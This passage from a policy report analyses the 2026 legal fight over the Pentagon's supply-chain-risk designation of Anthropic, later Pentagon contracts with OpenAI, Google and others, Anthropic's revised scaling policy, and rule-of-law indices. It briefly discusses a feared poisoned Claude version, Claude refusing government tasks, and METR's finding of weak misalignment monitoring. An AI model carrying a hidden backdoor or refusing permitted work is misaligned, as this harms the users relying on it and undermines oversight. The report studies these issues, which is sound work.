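Civilian agencies complied quickly. That same Friday, the General Services Administration, which buys software for much of the government, suspended Claude on its shared AI service, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to it. State Department staff were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". On Saturday the Nuclear Regulatory Commission denied a request to use Claude, and on Monday the Treasury secretary announced that his department was ending all use of Anthropic's products. Agencies can ordinarily change their software when they like,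 but these agencies cited the president's order, not any fault in Claude. A few bodies, including the Social Security Administration and the Federal Reserve Board, apparently did nothing.

The department wrote its justification afterwards, in a four-page memo that Michael finished on March 2. The memo was the only analysis behind the designation, and in it he called Anthropic a "hostile party" that could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

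### Why the case ran in two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes that each let officials exclude a supplier to protect sensitive computer systems. Congress passed them eight years apart, and they define a supply chain risk differently and provide different routes for appeal.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense authorization act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
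| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, "or otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Supplier's right to be heard first | None in the statute | Notice and a chance to respond, which officials may delay in an emergency |
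| Which court | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |
| Result by December 2026 | Lin ruled for Anthropic | A panel ruled for the government |

Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. It needed to win both to get back into the department's systems, because either designation was enough to keep it out.

The courts quickly disagreed. On March 26, less than a month after Trump's post, Lin temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's order and the § 3252 designation. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military obtained AI during an active conflict.

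### Judge Lin's ruling

In her final decision on August 27, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Hegseth had complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had risen. The department had accepted the two bans for two years, and its records did not mention a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. Lin also thought the orders were far too broad to be explained by concern for military systems. If the department distrusted Anthropic, it could have stopped buying from the company without also cutting it off from the Treasury.

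She also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the orders took effect. The government may skip this step in an emergency, but Lin saw no evidence of one. A hearing could have made a difference, because Michael's main fear was based on a mistake about how Claude worked. Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the military had installed it, and the government stopped arguing otherwise. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

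The government's remaining worry was that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version of Claude. Lin replied that the department tests each new version and decides when to install it. Tests might well miss a carefully hidden flaw, so the worry isn't absurd, but it applies to every AI developer that supplies the military.

Lin held that § 3252 concerns covert acts by an adversary, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The department's own rules also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it himself while negotiating the contract. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters discussed none. The government admitted that no statute allowed him to bar contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, though it would not agree to an injunction against the ban.

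The government also weakened its case by continuing to work with Anthropic. On April 7, after briefing officials at several agencies, the company announced that it would deploy Mythos, a new model, for defensive cybersecurity work. Ten days later, Amodei had "productive and constructive" talks about it with senior White House officials. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of War, began deploying Mythos around the same time. The government gave her no evidence to explain why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable risk. The disputed terms may not have been an obstacle, because finding software flaws involves neither autonomous weapons nor mass surveillance. That explanation would fit a contract dispute much better than a fear of sabotage.

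Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin also left the department free to stop buying Claude.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On September 25 a panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 designation by two votes to one. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief for Anthropic, explains how the two judges read the statute. They took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arrange, operate or control a product, with or without a bad motive, and "deny" to mean decline to allow its use. The designation therefore depended on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

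Katsas pointed to evidence that Claude might not do what the military needed. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into the model had stopped it from performing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an ongoing overseas operation.

Lin had treated what seem to be the same events as minor. She noted that the CDC had been using the wrong version of Claude, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation but done nothing to stop it. Amodei had since told the department that he did not object to that use.

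The refusals support the government's case better than the dispute over the operation does, since a model that unexpectedly declines a task could endanger troops. But removing the two bans from the contract would not have changed how Anthropic trained Claude. If the department had been worried mainly about refusals, it would have needed a differently trained model, but Hegseth did not demand one on February 24.

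The panel also rejected the constitutional claims that Lin had accepted. It held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion afterwards. Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he did not think the advocacy had caused the exclusion. Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, and the department had still given it a large contract. Officials acted only when the company rejected the "all lawful uses" term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints this part of his opinion.

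Katsas stressed that the department had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years, and Lin stressed that it had tolerated the restrictions for just as long. Both are true, but Anthropic announced its final refusal in a public statement, so the timing cannot show whether the government was punishing the refusal or the speech. Hegseth's ultimatum supports Katsas's view that it was the refusal, because he asked Anthropic to accept a contract term and did not ask it to keep quiet. The memo and the breadth of the February 27 orders support Lin's view that it was the speech. The government may have had both motives, excluding Anthropic because it refused and responding much more harshly because it did so publicly.

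Katsas's explanation may be more worrying for other developers. If the government was punishing Anthropic's public criticism, a company could protect itself by negotiating quietly. But if it was punishing the refusal itself, any developer that keeps a restriction the department dislikes is at risk, even if it negotiates quietly.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

At the hearing in May, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). She dissented because she thought § 4713 did not authorize the exclusion, which meant she did not need to decide the constitutional questions. CCIA quotes her as saying that Congress was concerned about "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts". She argued that the majority's reading makes a contractor a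 risk simply for being willing and able to enforce terms that the department considers too restrictive.

The statute's wording gives some support to both sides. When a list of specific acts ends with "or otherwise", courts often read the last item as similar to the others. Sabotage and malicious tampering both imply ill will, which supports Henderson. But the majority could reply that Congress mentioned motive when it wanted to, since it put "maliciously" before only one item and someone can extract data without malice. The statute also covers "any person", while the older one covers only "an adversary". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats.

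The consequences of the majority's reading are harder to defend. Almost every software license forbids something, such as copying the program or sharing an account. If motive doesn't matter, most of the military's software suppliers could fit the definition. The main limit on the secretary would then be his own finding that an exclusion is necessary for national security, which judges are reluctant to question.

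The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* notes that Trump appointed Katsas and Rao. Another Republican president, George H. W. Bush, appointed Henderson, so the votes did not simply follow party lines.

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed earlier rulings that had favored the executive.

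Until then, both rulings apply. Lin's ruling allows civilian agencies to use Claude and military contractors to use it in work unrelated to the military. The D.C. Circuit's ruling allows the department to exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The government's case rests on democratic accountability as well as the wording of a statute. Voters choose the president and Congress, Congress makes the laws, and officials answerable to both decide how to fight within those laws. Anthropic's managers are unelected, so if they can forbid a lawful military operation because they find it unwise or immoral, they take a share in decisions that belong to the public. Other suppliers might have different values, and a military that relied on ten suppliers could end up with ten sets of rules.

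The argument is also practical, because "mass surveillance" and "lethal autonomous warfare" don't have exact boundaries and someone has to interpret them, possibly in the middle of a battle. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them "in real time" for an exception. A general who isn't sure a system will be available has to plan without it. The pro-Trump America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit, argued that a vendor able to withhold, alter or put conditions on a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

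A buyer may also choose its vendor. The army does not have to buy a truck that the manufacturer forbids it to drive in a war zone, or explain its decision to the manufacturer. Even Lin called the department "undisputedly free" to pick another AI supplier.

All this seems enough to justify ending the contract. Anthropic did not dispute the department's right to do so, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. But the right to choose a vendor doesn't include the right to stop others from dealing with the one you rejected. The government told Lin that dropping Anthropic as a direct supplier would still leave it in the military's systems as a subcontractor. This is a fair point, and it could justify an exclusion limited to military work, much like the one the D.C. Circuit upheld, but it doesn't justify the order to civilian agencies or the ban on contractors' private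 dealings.

The word "veto", which Hegseth used in the meeting and again in his post, also exaggerates Anthropic's power. The company could not stop an operation, and would not have known that one was taking place. It could refuse to sign a contract, as any seller can, and it could sue if the government broke one. The department had agreed to the two bans, so enforcing them would have meant holding officials to their own promise. Michael's account of the telephone call is more troubling, since the military cannot wait for a supplier's permission during an attack. But Anthropic could not see how the military used its model, so it had no practical way to insist on such a call.

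The argument from democracy also applies to Hegseth's own powers. He is an appointed official, and the elected Congress set conditions for excluding a supplier. If Lin and Henderson are right about those conditions, Hegseth himself overrode Congress. Congress could settle the disagreement by explicitly giving him the wider power, or by banning the two uses, in which case "all lawful uses" would no longer include them.

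Amodei's argument about reliability doesn't require anyone to accept a company's moral views. A manufacturer that knows its product fails under certain conditions should say so, and might reasonably refuse to sell it for use under those conditions. The department could reply that it has its own testers and is entitled to accept the risk. That reply is more convincing for soldiers who volunteer to use an unreliable weapon than for nearby civilians, who haven't agreed to the risk.

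### The cost to Anthropic

In its court filings, Anthropic estimated that if all the orders stood, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other clients connected to the department. It put the total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". The $200 million agreement was a small part of this, and most of the damage would have come from private companies afraid to use Claude. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the orders. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

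These estimates come from Anthropic, which as the plaintiff had an incentive to make them large. The government replied that the company's revenue and valuation had risen in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because she had blocked most of the orders by late March, so the growth could not show what would have happened without her injunction. The growth does suggest that the narrower exclusion, which remained in force, did not cripple the company. No published figure isolates what Anthropic lost to that exclusion.

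The two parts of the punishment had different values of j in the inequality R > q(1 − j)L. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the broad orders would have cost Anthropic $4 billion and the military exclusion $300 million, and that the government was certain to impose both. If courts had a 90% chance of stopping the broad orders in time and a 20% chance of stopping the exclusion, the expected loss was 0.1 × $4 billion + 0.8 × $300 million = $640 million. Without courts, it would have been $4.3 billion. A company that valued its restrictions at $1 billion would keep them if courts could intervene and drop them if courts could not.

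Anthropic's R was probably high. It told the court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and many of its employees and customers had presumably chosen it partly for its position on safety. Other suppliers may have less to lose by complying. Trade associations told Lin that government contractors feared similar treatment.

### Did the policy survive?

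The bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans count as "kept", since Anthropic refused to remove them and still had not done so when it asked for a rehearing in October. They don't count as "kept by leaving", because Anthropic wanted to go on supplying the military and the government expelled it. But Anthropic had already agreed to remove most of its other restrictions on military use before the dispute became public. Because of those concessions, the two bans might look like what was left after a long negotiation rather than a firm stand.

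Anthropic's decision to keep the bans did not prevent the government from doing what they prohibit. Hegseth had other vendors, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. No one outside the government can confirm that the military obeyed the bans while it was using Claude, because Anthropic could not see the prompts. As the department removes Claude from its systems, the bans will restrict fewer military users and will matter mainly as terms the department would have to accept to use Claude again.

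## How have other American developers' commitments changed, and was the state the cause?

While Anthropic refused to drop its two bans, other American developers accepted contracts that let the military use their models for any lawful purpose. On the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, Anthropic also loosened its separate promises about when it would stop training dangerous models. The Pentagon did not necessarily cause all of these changes, because companies also weaken promises to keep up with competitors or because they have changed their minds about a risk. The state is the most likely cause where officials asked for the particular change and could punish a refusal. Google made an earlier change, in February 2025, without any known demand from officials.

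### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google then published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and technology for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". Google deleted the list on February 4, 2025. In its new principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", according to The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025).

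Google's old pledge not to build weapons counts as "dropped". Anyone could have checked whether Google was keeping it, because building a weapon would have broken it. Under the new principles, Google could build one and say that the human oversight was appropriate.

Fortune (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended President Trump's inauguration. The timing suggests that Google was trying to get along with the new government, but it isn't evidence that the government threatened the company. Two senior executives gave Google's reasons in a blog post, *Responsible AI*. They cited a "global competition" for AI leadership and said that companies and democratic governments should work together on AI that "supports national security". They did not mention the deleted pledge. They wrote that experience had deepened Google's understanding of AI's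 risks, but they did not say what it had learned about weapons or surveillance, so a revised view of the risk is the least convincing explanation.

Google probably wanted government work that the pledge ruled out. Its managers may also have expected officials to demand the change eventually. If so, state pressure contributed to the decision without leaving a record.

In the same post, Google announced a stricter version of its frontier safety framework, adding recommendations for protecting models against theft, a procedure for preventing misuse, and measures against a model that deliberately undermines human control. The promises Google strengthened restrained only Google itself, while those it dropped could have led it to refuse the government something.

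### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI reached its agreement on February 27, 2026, the day the government expelled Anthropic, and published parts of it the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines. The military may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The first two are close to Anthropic's bans.

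The contract is weaker than the red lines. It allows "all lawful purposes", and bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no law or policy requires human control, this clause forbids nothing. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so officials could not loosen the limit by rewriting them. The published text gives a date for one directive, on testing autonomous weapons, but the prohibition itself has no date, so a government lawyer might well disagree with OpenAI's reading.

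OpenAI relies more on controlling the system itself. It runs the model on cloud servers, not on devices such as drones. It also operates classifiers, programs that check for forbidden uses, and assigns employees with security clearances to the work. Anthropic had agreed to stronger wording but could not see what military users typed. OpenAI is therefore more likely to notice a breach, and says it could then end the contract. Keeping the model in the cloud may not rule out autonomous weapons, as OpenAI claims it does, because a distant server can send instructions over a network.

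On March 2 OpenAI and the department added a clause that forbids the department to "intentionally" use the system to spy on Americans at home, including through personal data that the government buys from companies. The coverage of purchased data matters because Amodei had warned that existing law was not written for what AI can do with surveillance. The department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. The word "intentionally" leaves some room for dispute, but the department had accepted something close to one of Anthropic's bans three days after expelling Anthropic. This makes it harder to believe that the department found the ban itself intolerable.

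OpenAI's red line on weapons counts as "narrowed" and its red line on surveillance as mostly "kept". OpenAI had no earlier contract for classified work, so these labels compare what it told the public with the contract it signed.

State pressure clearly shaped the terms of OpenAI's deal with the Defense Department. Hegseth had ordered in January that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause, and OpenAI signed just after seeing what happened to Anthropic, which had refused. But OpenAI also gained a customer from a rival. OpenAI says it wanted to calm the dispute, asked the department to offer every developer the same terms, and opposed Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* quotes Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, as saying that OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI had accepted the same "compromise that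 Anthropic was offered, and rejected".

### The other suppliers

xAI had signed its agreement before OpenAI did. Google followed on April 27, when it amended an existing contract to make its Gemini models available on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". By early May, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, Fortune (2026) reports.

These six companies have different businesses, so the similar wording in their contracts almost certainly came from the buyer. Competition helps explain why they accepted it, since each new signature made refusing look stranger and gave the department another supplier to turn to. It is common and legitimate for large customers to insist on standard terms, but this pressure was unusual because the government had also tried to stop other customers from dealing with the one company that refused. Fortune mentions the argument that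 a company refusing the clause could face significant legal and business risks.

A company could sign without breaking a promise. Nvidia may never have promised to refuse the military anything. Google had made such a promise but deleted it fourteen months before signing. The deletion had already lowered R, which is what a company loses by giving way, in the inequality R > q(1 − j)L. Some employees objected to the new contract, as others had objected to Maven, but they could no longer cite a published pledge. Google told its staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military.

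Google did turn down some military work. In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Tom's Hardware. Google had no published ban on weapons at the time. But leaving an optional contest is much easier than refusing a clause that the Pentagon wants in every contract.

### How procurement terms reach a model's behavior

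A government that buys a model can also influence how the model answers. On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that tells federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it should not favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them.

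The order requires agencies to include the principles in their contracts. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke the principles and failed to fix the problem, the supplier pays the cost of removing the model. A developer can show compliance by disclosing documents such as its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything. The order allows exceptions for national security systems. It does not cover what companies sell to the public, and it states that the government should hesitate to regulate private products.

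In practice, the separation may not be complete. Training a model is expensive, so a developer that wants federal customers may prefer changing one model for everybody to maintaining two. It can leave the public model unchanged by giving agencies a different system prompt or a specially trained version, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. Developers seldom publish enough about their training for outsiders to tell whether the order changed the answers ordinary users receive.

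Many people would agree that a model should be truthful and nonpartisan but disagree about which answers are partisan. Under the order, agencies make that judgment first, which gives officials some of the discretion that Chinese regulators have over chatbots. American developers have much less to lose, though, because they risk only their federal sales, whereas a Chinese company must register before it can offer a chatbot to the public.

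According to a report in The Information, cited in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), Google agreed in its classified contract to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI kept "full discretion" over its own. If this is right, the government has more direct influence over Google's safeguards, because officials can ask Google to change what the model refuses without renegotiating the contract. OpenAI's discretion carries a different risk, which is that the department could treat the company as a danger. The D.C. Circuit's September ruling allows this when a supplier's product refuses tasks, whatever the supplier's motive, and OpenAI, which runs its classifiers itself, has more power to block a military user than Anthropic ever had.

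### Anthropic's revised scaling policy

Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is the model for many others. Anthropic first published it in September 2023 and replaced it with a heavily rewritten version on February 24, 2026. The table compares version 2.2, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), with version 3.0, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). "ASL-3" is Anthropic's name for the safeguards it adopted in May 2025, mainly against the use of its models to make chemical and biological weapons.

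| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Central promise | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | To maintain some safeguards whatever competitors do, and to recommend stronger ones for the whole industry |
| Pausing | Pause training if a new model needs ASL-3 security that is not yet in place | For the most capable models, delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it does not |
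| Protecting weights from hostile states | Required at the highest threshold for automated AI research | A recommendation for the industry |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Kept or improved |
| Public reporting | Summaries of tests and safeguards when releasing a model | A risk report every three to six months, and a public list of safety goals |

A footnote in the old version of Anthropic's policy already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. The new version makes this dependence on competitors much more obvious.

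Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organization GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. They had thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They also welcomed the risk reports, which can cover models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they worried that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the extra reporting. This report counts the promise to pause as "dropped", although Anthropic kept its existing safeguards.

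### Did the Pentagon cause the change?

Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* notes that the new policy appeared on the same day as the news of Hegseth's ultimatum. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal the two were unrelated. The denial is weak evidence, because a company that had given in to pressure would probably say the same.

The clauses that changed are better evidence, and they make it seem unlikely that Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy to placate Hegseth. He wanted the company to remove two restrictions from its military contract. Neither was in the scaling policy, which deals with catastrophic risks and leaves ordinary rules on use to a separate document. The rewrite did not allow the department any use of Claude that Anthropic had previously refused, and two days later Amodei publicly rejected Hegseth's demand.

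Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, had also been pushing for it for about a year. The old policy required board approval and consultation with an outside trust before any change, which would have been hard to arrange in response to a meeting that morning. The department's broader dispute with Anthropic began in the fall of 2025, so it overlapped with work on the rewrite, and an official might have disliked a supplier that could stop producing new models. But there is no sign that anyone in government asked Anthropic to drop the promise.

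In explaining the new version, Anthropic (2026) also said it had hoped that reaching a dangerous threshold would persuade governments to require safeguards from everyone, but it instead found "an anti-regulatory political climate". In this account, the government weakened the promise by failing to bind Anthropic's competitors, rather than by threatening Anthropic. However, California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish safety frameworks, and Anthropic meets those requirements in a separate document.

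Competition best explains the loss of the pause promise. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by CP24 (2026). Suppose, with invented numbers, that three developers each add one percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe. If one pauses and the others change nothing, the total falls from 3% to 2%. But if the other two take over its customers and researchers, and each comes to add 1.4 points, the total falls only to 2.8%. If each comes to add more than 1.5 points, the total rises above 3%, so the pause has increased the risk.

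Anthropic fears something like the last case. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it is very convenient for a company that would lose a great deal by pausing, and every other developer can use it too. Nobody can measure the quantities involved well enough to show when it is true. Williams and Freund suggest that a pause might also alarm governments into acting, an effect the arithmetic leaves out.

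Anthropic had also changed its mind about how well thresholds work. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that they are safe, but passing those tests doesn't show that they are dangerous. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop work, which gave it a reason not to admit this. Some of the safeguards may also have been unachievable. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". None of this shows that the danger is smaller than Anthropic once thought.

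### Promises that weakened without a threat

Anthropic loosened parts of its policy well before its dispute with the Pentagon. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full tests of its models from three months to six, saying that frequent testing left too little time to improve the tests. According to Williams and Freund, it also widened its exception for reckless competitors, which had covered only an "extreme emergency". In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define tests for the next level of safeguards in advance. On May 14, 2025, it decided that ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, and it activated ASL-3 that month.

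Some of these changes may have been improvements, and Anthropic added new thresholds during the same period. But the company repeatedly found that a promise was harder to keep than it had expected, and adjusted the promise. It has kept revising the policy since the dispute, reaching version 3.4 in July 2026.

The White House commitments provide evidence from more companies. The government had asked for these promises, so companies had no reason to fear that keeping them would anger officials. Wang and colleagues found an average score of 53%, counting only what each company had published and not leaks or press reports.

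The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies that signed earlier also tended to score higher. Apple came last, but it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. Some low scores for the security of model weights are a little unfair, because not every signatory mainly develops models. The study measured compliance at one date, so it cannot show whether promises weakened over time. It does show that companies can leave promises unfulfilled, or at least undocumented, when nobody is threatening them. The White House had created no system for checking whether companies kept their promises.

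Stelling, Murray and colleagues, who rated safety frameworks for the nonprofit SaferAI, found similar weaknesses in what companies promised. They used 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries, covering how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks and who is responsible. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Most companies had not set numerical limits on acceptable risk or said clearly what would make them stop development. The ratings cover only the written frameworks, so a careful company with a badly written one could score poorly.

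### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The research group METR looked beyond Anthropic's published framework when it reviewed part of a risk report in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

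METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review supports the new policy, since the risk reports gave METR a specific claim to examine and METR could publish an unflattering conclusion. It also gives reason for concern about what replaced the promise to pause. If low risk depends on limited capabilities, the risk may rise as models improve, and Anthropic's tests might not detect the change. The old policy would then have put more of the burden on Anthropic to show that it was safe to continue. METR found no state pressure behind these weaknesses, and the technical difficulty of assessing a model's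 goals is enough to explain them.

### The pauses of late 2026

In November 2026, two American developers accepted delays that they described as safety measures. On November 18, OpenAI published an account of how it manages risks from training to release, in which it said it had paused internal training of a model to meet its safety standards. According to 刘, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January to allow more time for safeguards. On November 30, Amodei also proposed considering a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

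When training is expensive and competitors are close behind, even a short delay can lose a company money and customers, so these decisions are evidence against the view that companies always put competition ahead of safety. Anthropic made its decision nine months after dropping its general promise to pause. It may have judged that it had a clear lead, in which case its new policy could have required a delay, or it may have acted without any obligation. Waiting is also easier when a leading rival has just paused, so Anthropic may have had less to lose by delaying.

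The delays might have less flattering explanations. A developer that is short of chips or needs to fix a technical problem might prefer to call the delay a safety measure. A company that says its next model needs extra safeguards is also telling customers that the model will be powerful. To judge how much of the delay was due to safety, outsiders would need to know what the companies' tests found and what each company would otherwise have done. Neither company is known to have acted on a government order. A two-month postponement is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause that Anthropic once promised.

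## How far do the Russian and Chinese cases apply to the United States?

Firms in Russia and China often gave way because nobody would overrule the officials who threatened them. American courts can overrule officials, though they disagreed in Anthropic's case. The Russian and Chinese cases therefore apply to American developers only to the extent that courts, Congress and elections no longer restrain the government, or that companies no longer rely on those restraints. By most measures these restraints weakened in 2025 but remained far stronger than in Russia or China. Even so, nine large American law firms gave in to the president without challenging in court his power to punish them.

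### Measuring the rule of law

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, scores countries from 0 to 1 on liberal democracy, which combines fair elections with civil liberties and checks on the executive. V-Dem lowered the US score from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025. Only 36 of the 25,464 yearly scores in its data, which go back to 1789, followed a larger one-year drop. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) ranks the United States 51st of 179 countries, down from 20th. China is among the lowest scorers, and both it and Russia have scored below 0.1 in recent years, so the US drop was roughly a quarter of the gap between its 2024 score and theirs.

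The parts of the score matter more to a company than the total. V-Dem's measure of how well the legislature restrains the executive fell from 0.86 to 0.61, but its measure for courts fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. The American j, the chance that a court stops a punishment in time, may therefore have fallen much less than one would infer from the total.

The World Justice Project (2025), a research organization, ranked the United States 26th of 142 countries for rule of law in 2024 and 27th of 143 in 2025, while Russia and China were in the lower half of the table. The US rank barely changed even though its score fell, because the scores of 68% of countries also fell, as van der Klok reports in *Rule of Law Recession Accelerates as Authoritarian Trend Deepens, WJP Index Finds*. The index also covers crime, corruption and ordinary civil courts, which a president can't change much in a year.

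Both indices depend on people's judgment. V-Dem usually has five or more experts rate each indicator separately, and gives a range of 0.51 to 0.62 for the US score. The World Justice Project draws on 4,100 legal experts and more than 215,000 members of the public, according to The New Times' *Rwanda leads Africa in rule of law, report says*. Separate raters can still share a bias. Many of V-Dem's experts are academics, and the Trump administration has cut universities' funding, so some may have scored the US harshly. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng have argued that more objective measures, such as how often incumbents lose elections, showed little worldwide decline in democracy in the years before 2025.

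Court records provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's scoring. American judges normally presume that officials have acted properly and given their real reasons. *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (5th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley, 2026) collects cases since January 2025 in which the government's conduct gave courts grounds to stop presuming this. These cases reflect badly on the officials, but they could raise j, because a skeptical judge is more likely to stop officials.

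Independent judges can protect a company only from illegal punishments, and the Supreme Court has been expanding the president's legal powers. In June 2026 it ruled that presidents may fire members of independent agencies at will, as Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits* reports. One such agency, the Federal Trade Commission, brings antitrust and consumer cases against technology companies. The president can now remove a commissioner who refuses to bring a case, or who insists on bringing one. But in October a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking his deployment of the National Guard in Los Angeles, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Blocks Trump's Calif. National Guard Deployment*.

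### The orders against law firms

In early 2025 Trump issued orders and memos against law firms connected with his political opponents. The orders aimed to strip the firms' lawyers of security clearances, restrict their access to federal buildings and cancel the firms' government contracts, according to States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*. They also threatened contracts held by the firms' clients, which gave any client with federal business a reason to change lawyers immediately.

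Nine large law firms made deals with the White House and pledged a total of $940 million in free legal work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Rattles Top Law Firms Before Bowing Out of Court Fight* (2026). Paul Weiss, the only one of the nine that had been targeted by an executive order, pledged $40 million. The other eight settled to avoid an order and pledged $100 million or $125 million each.

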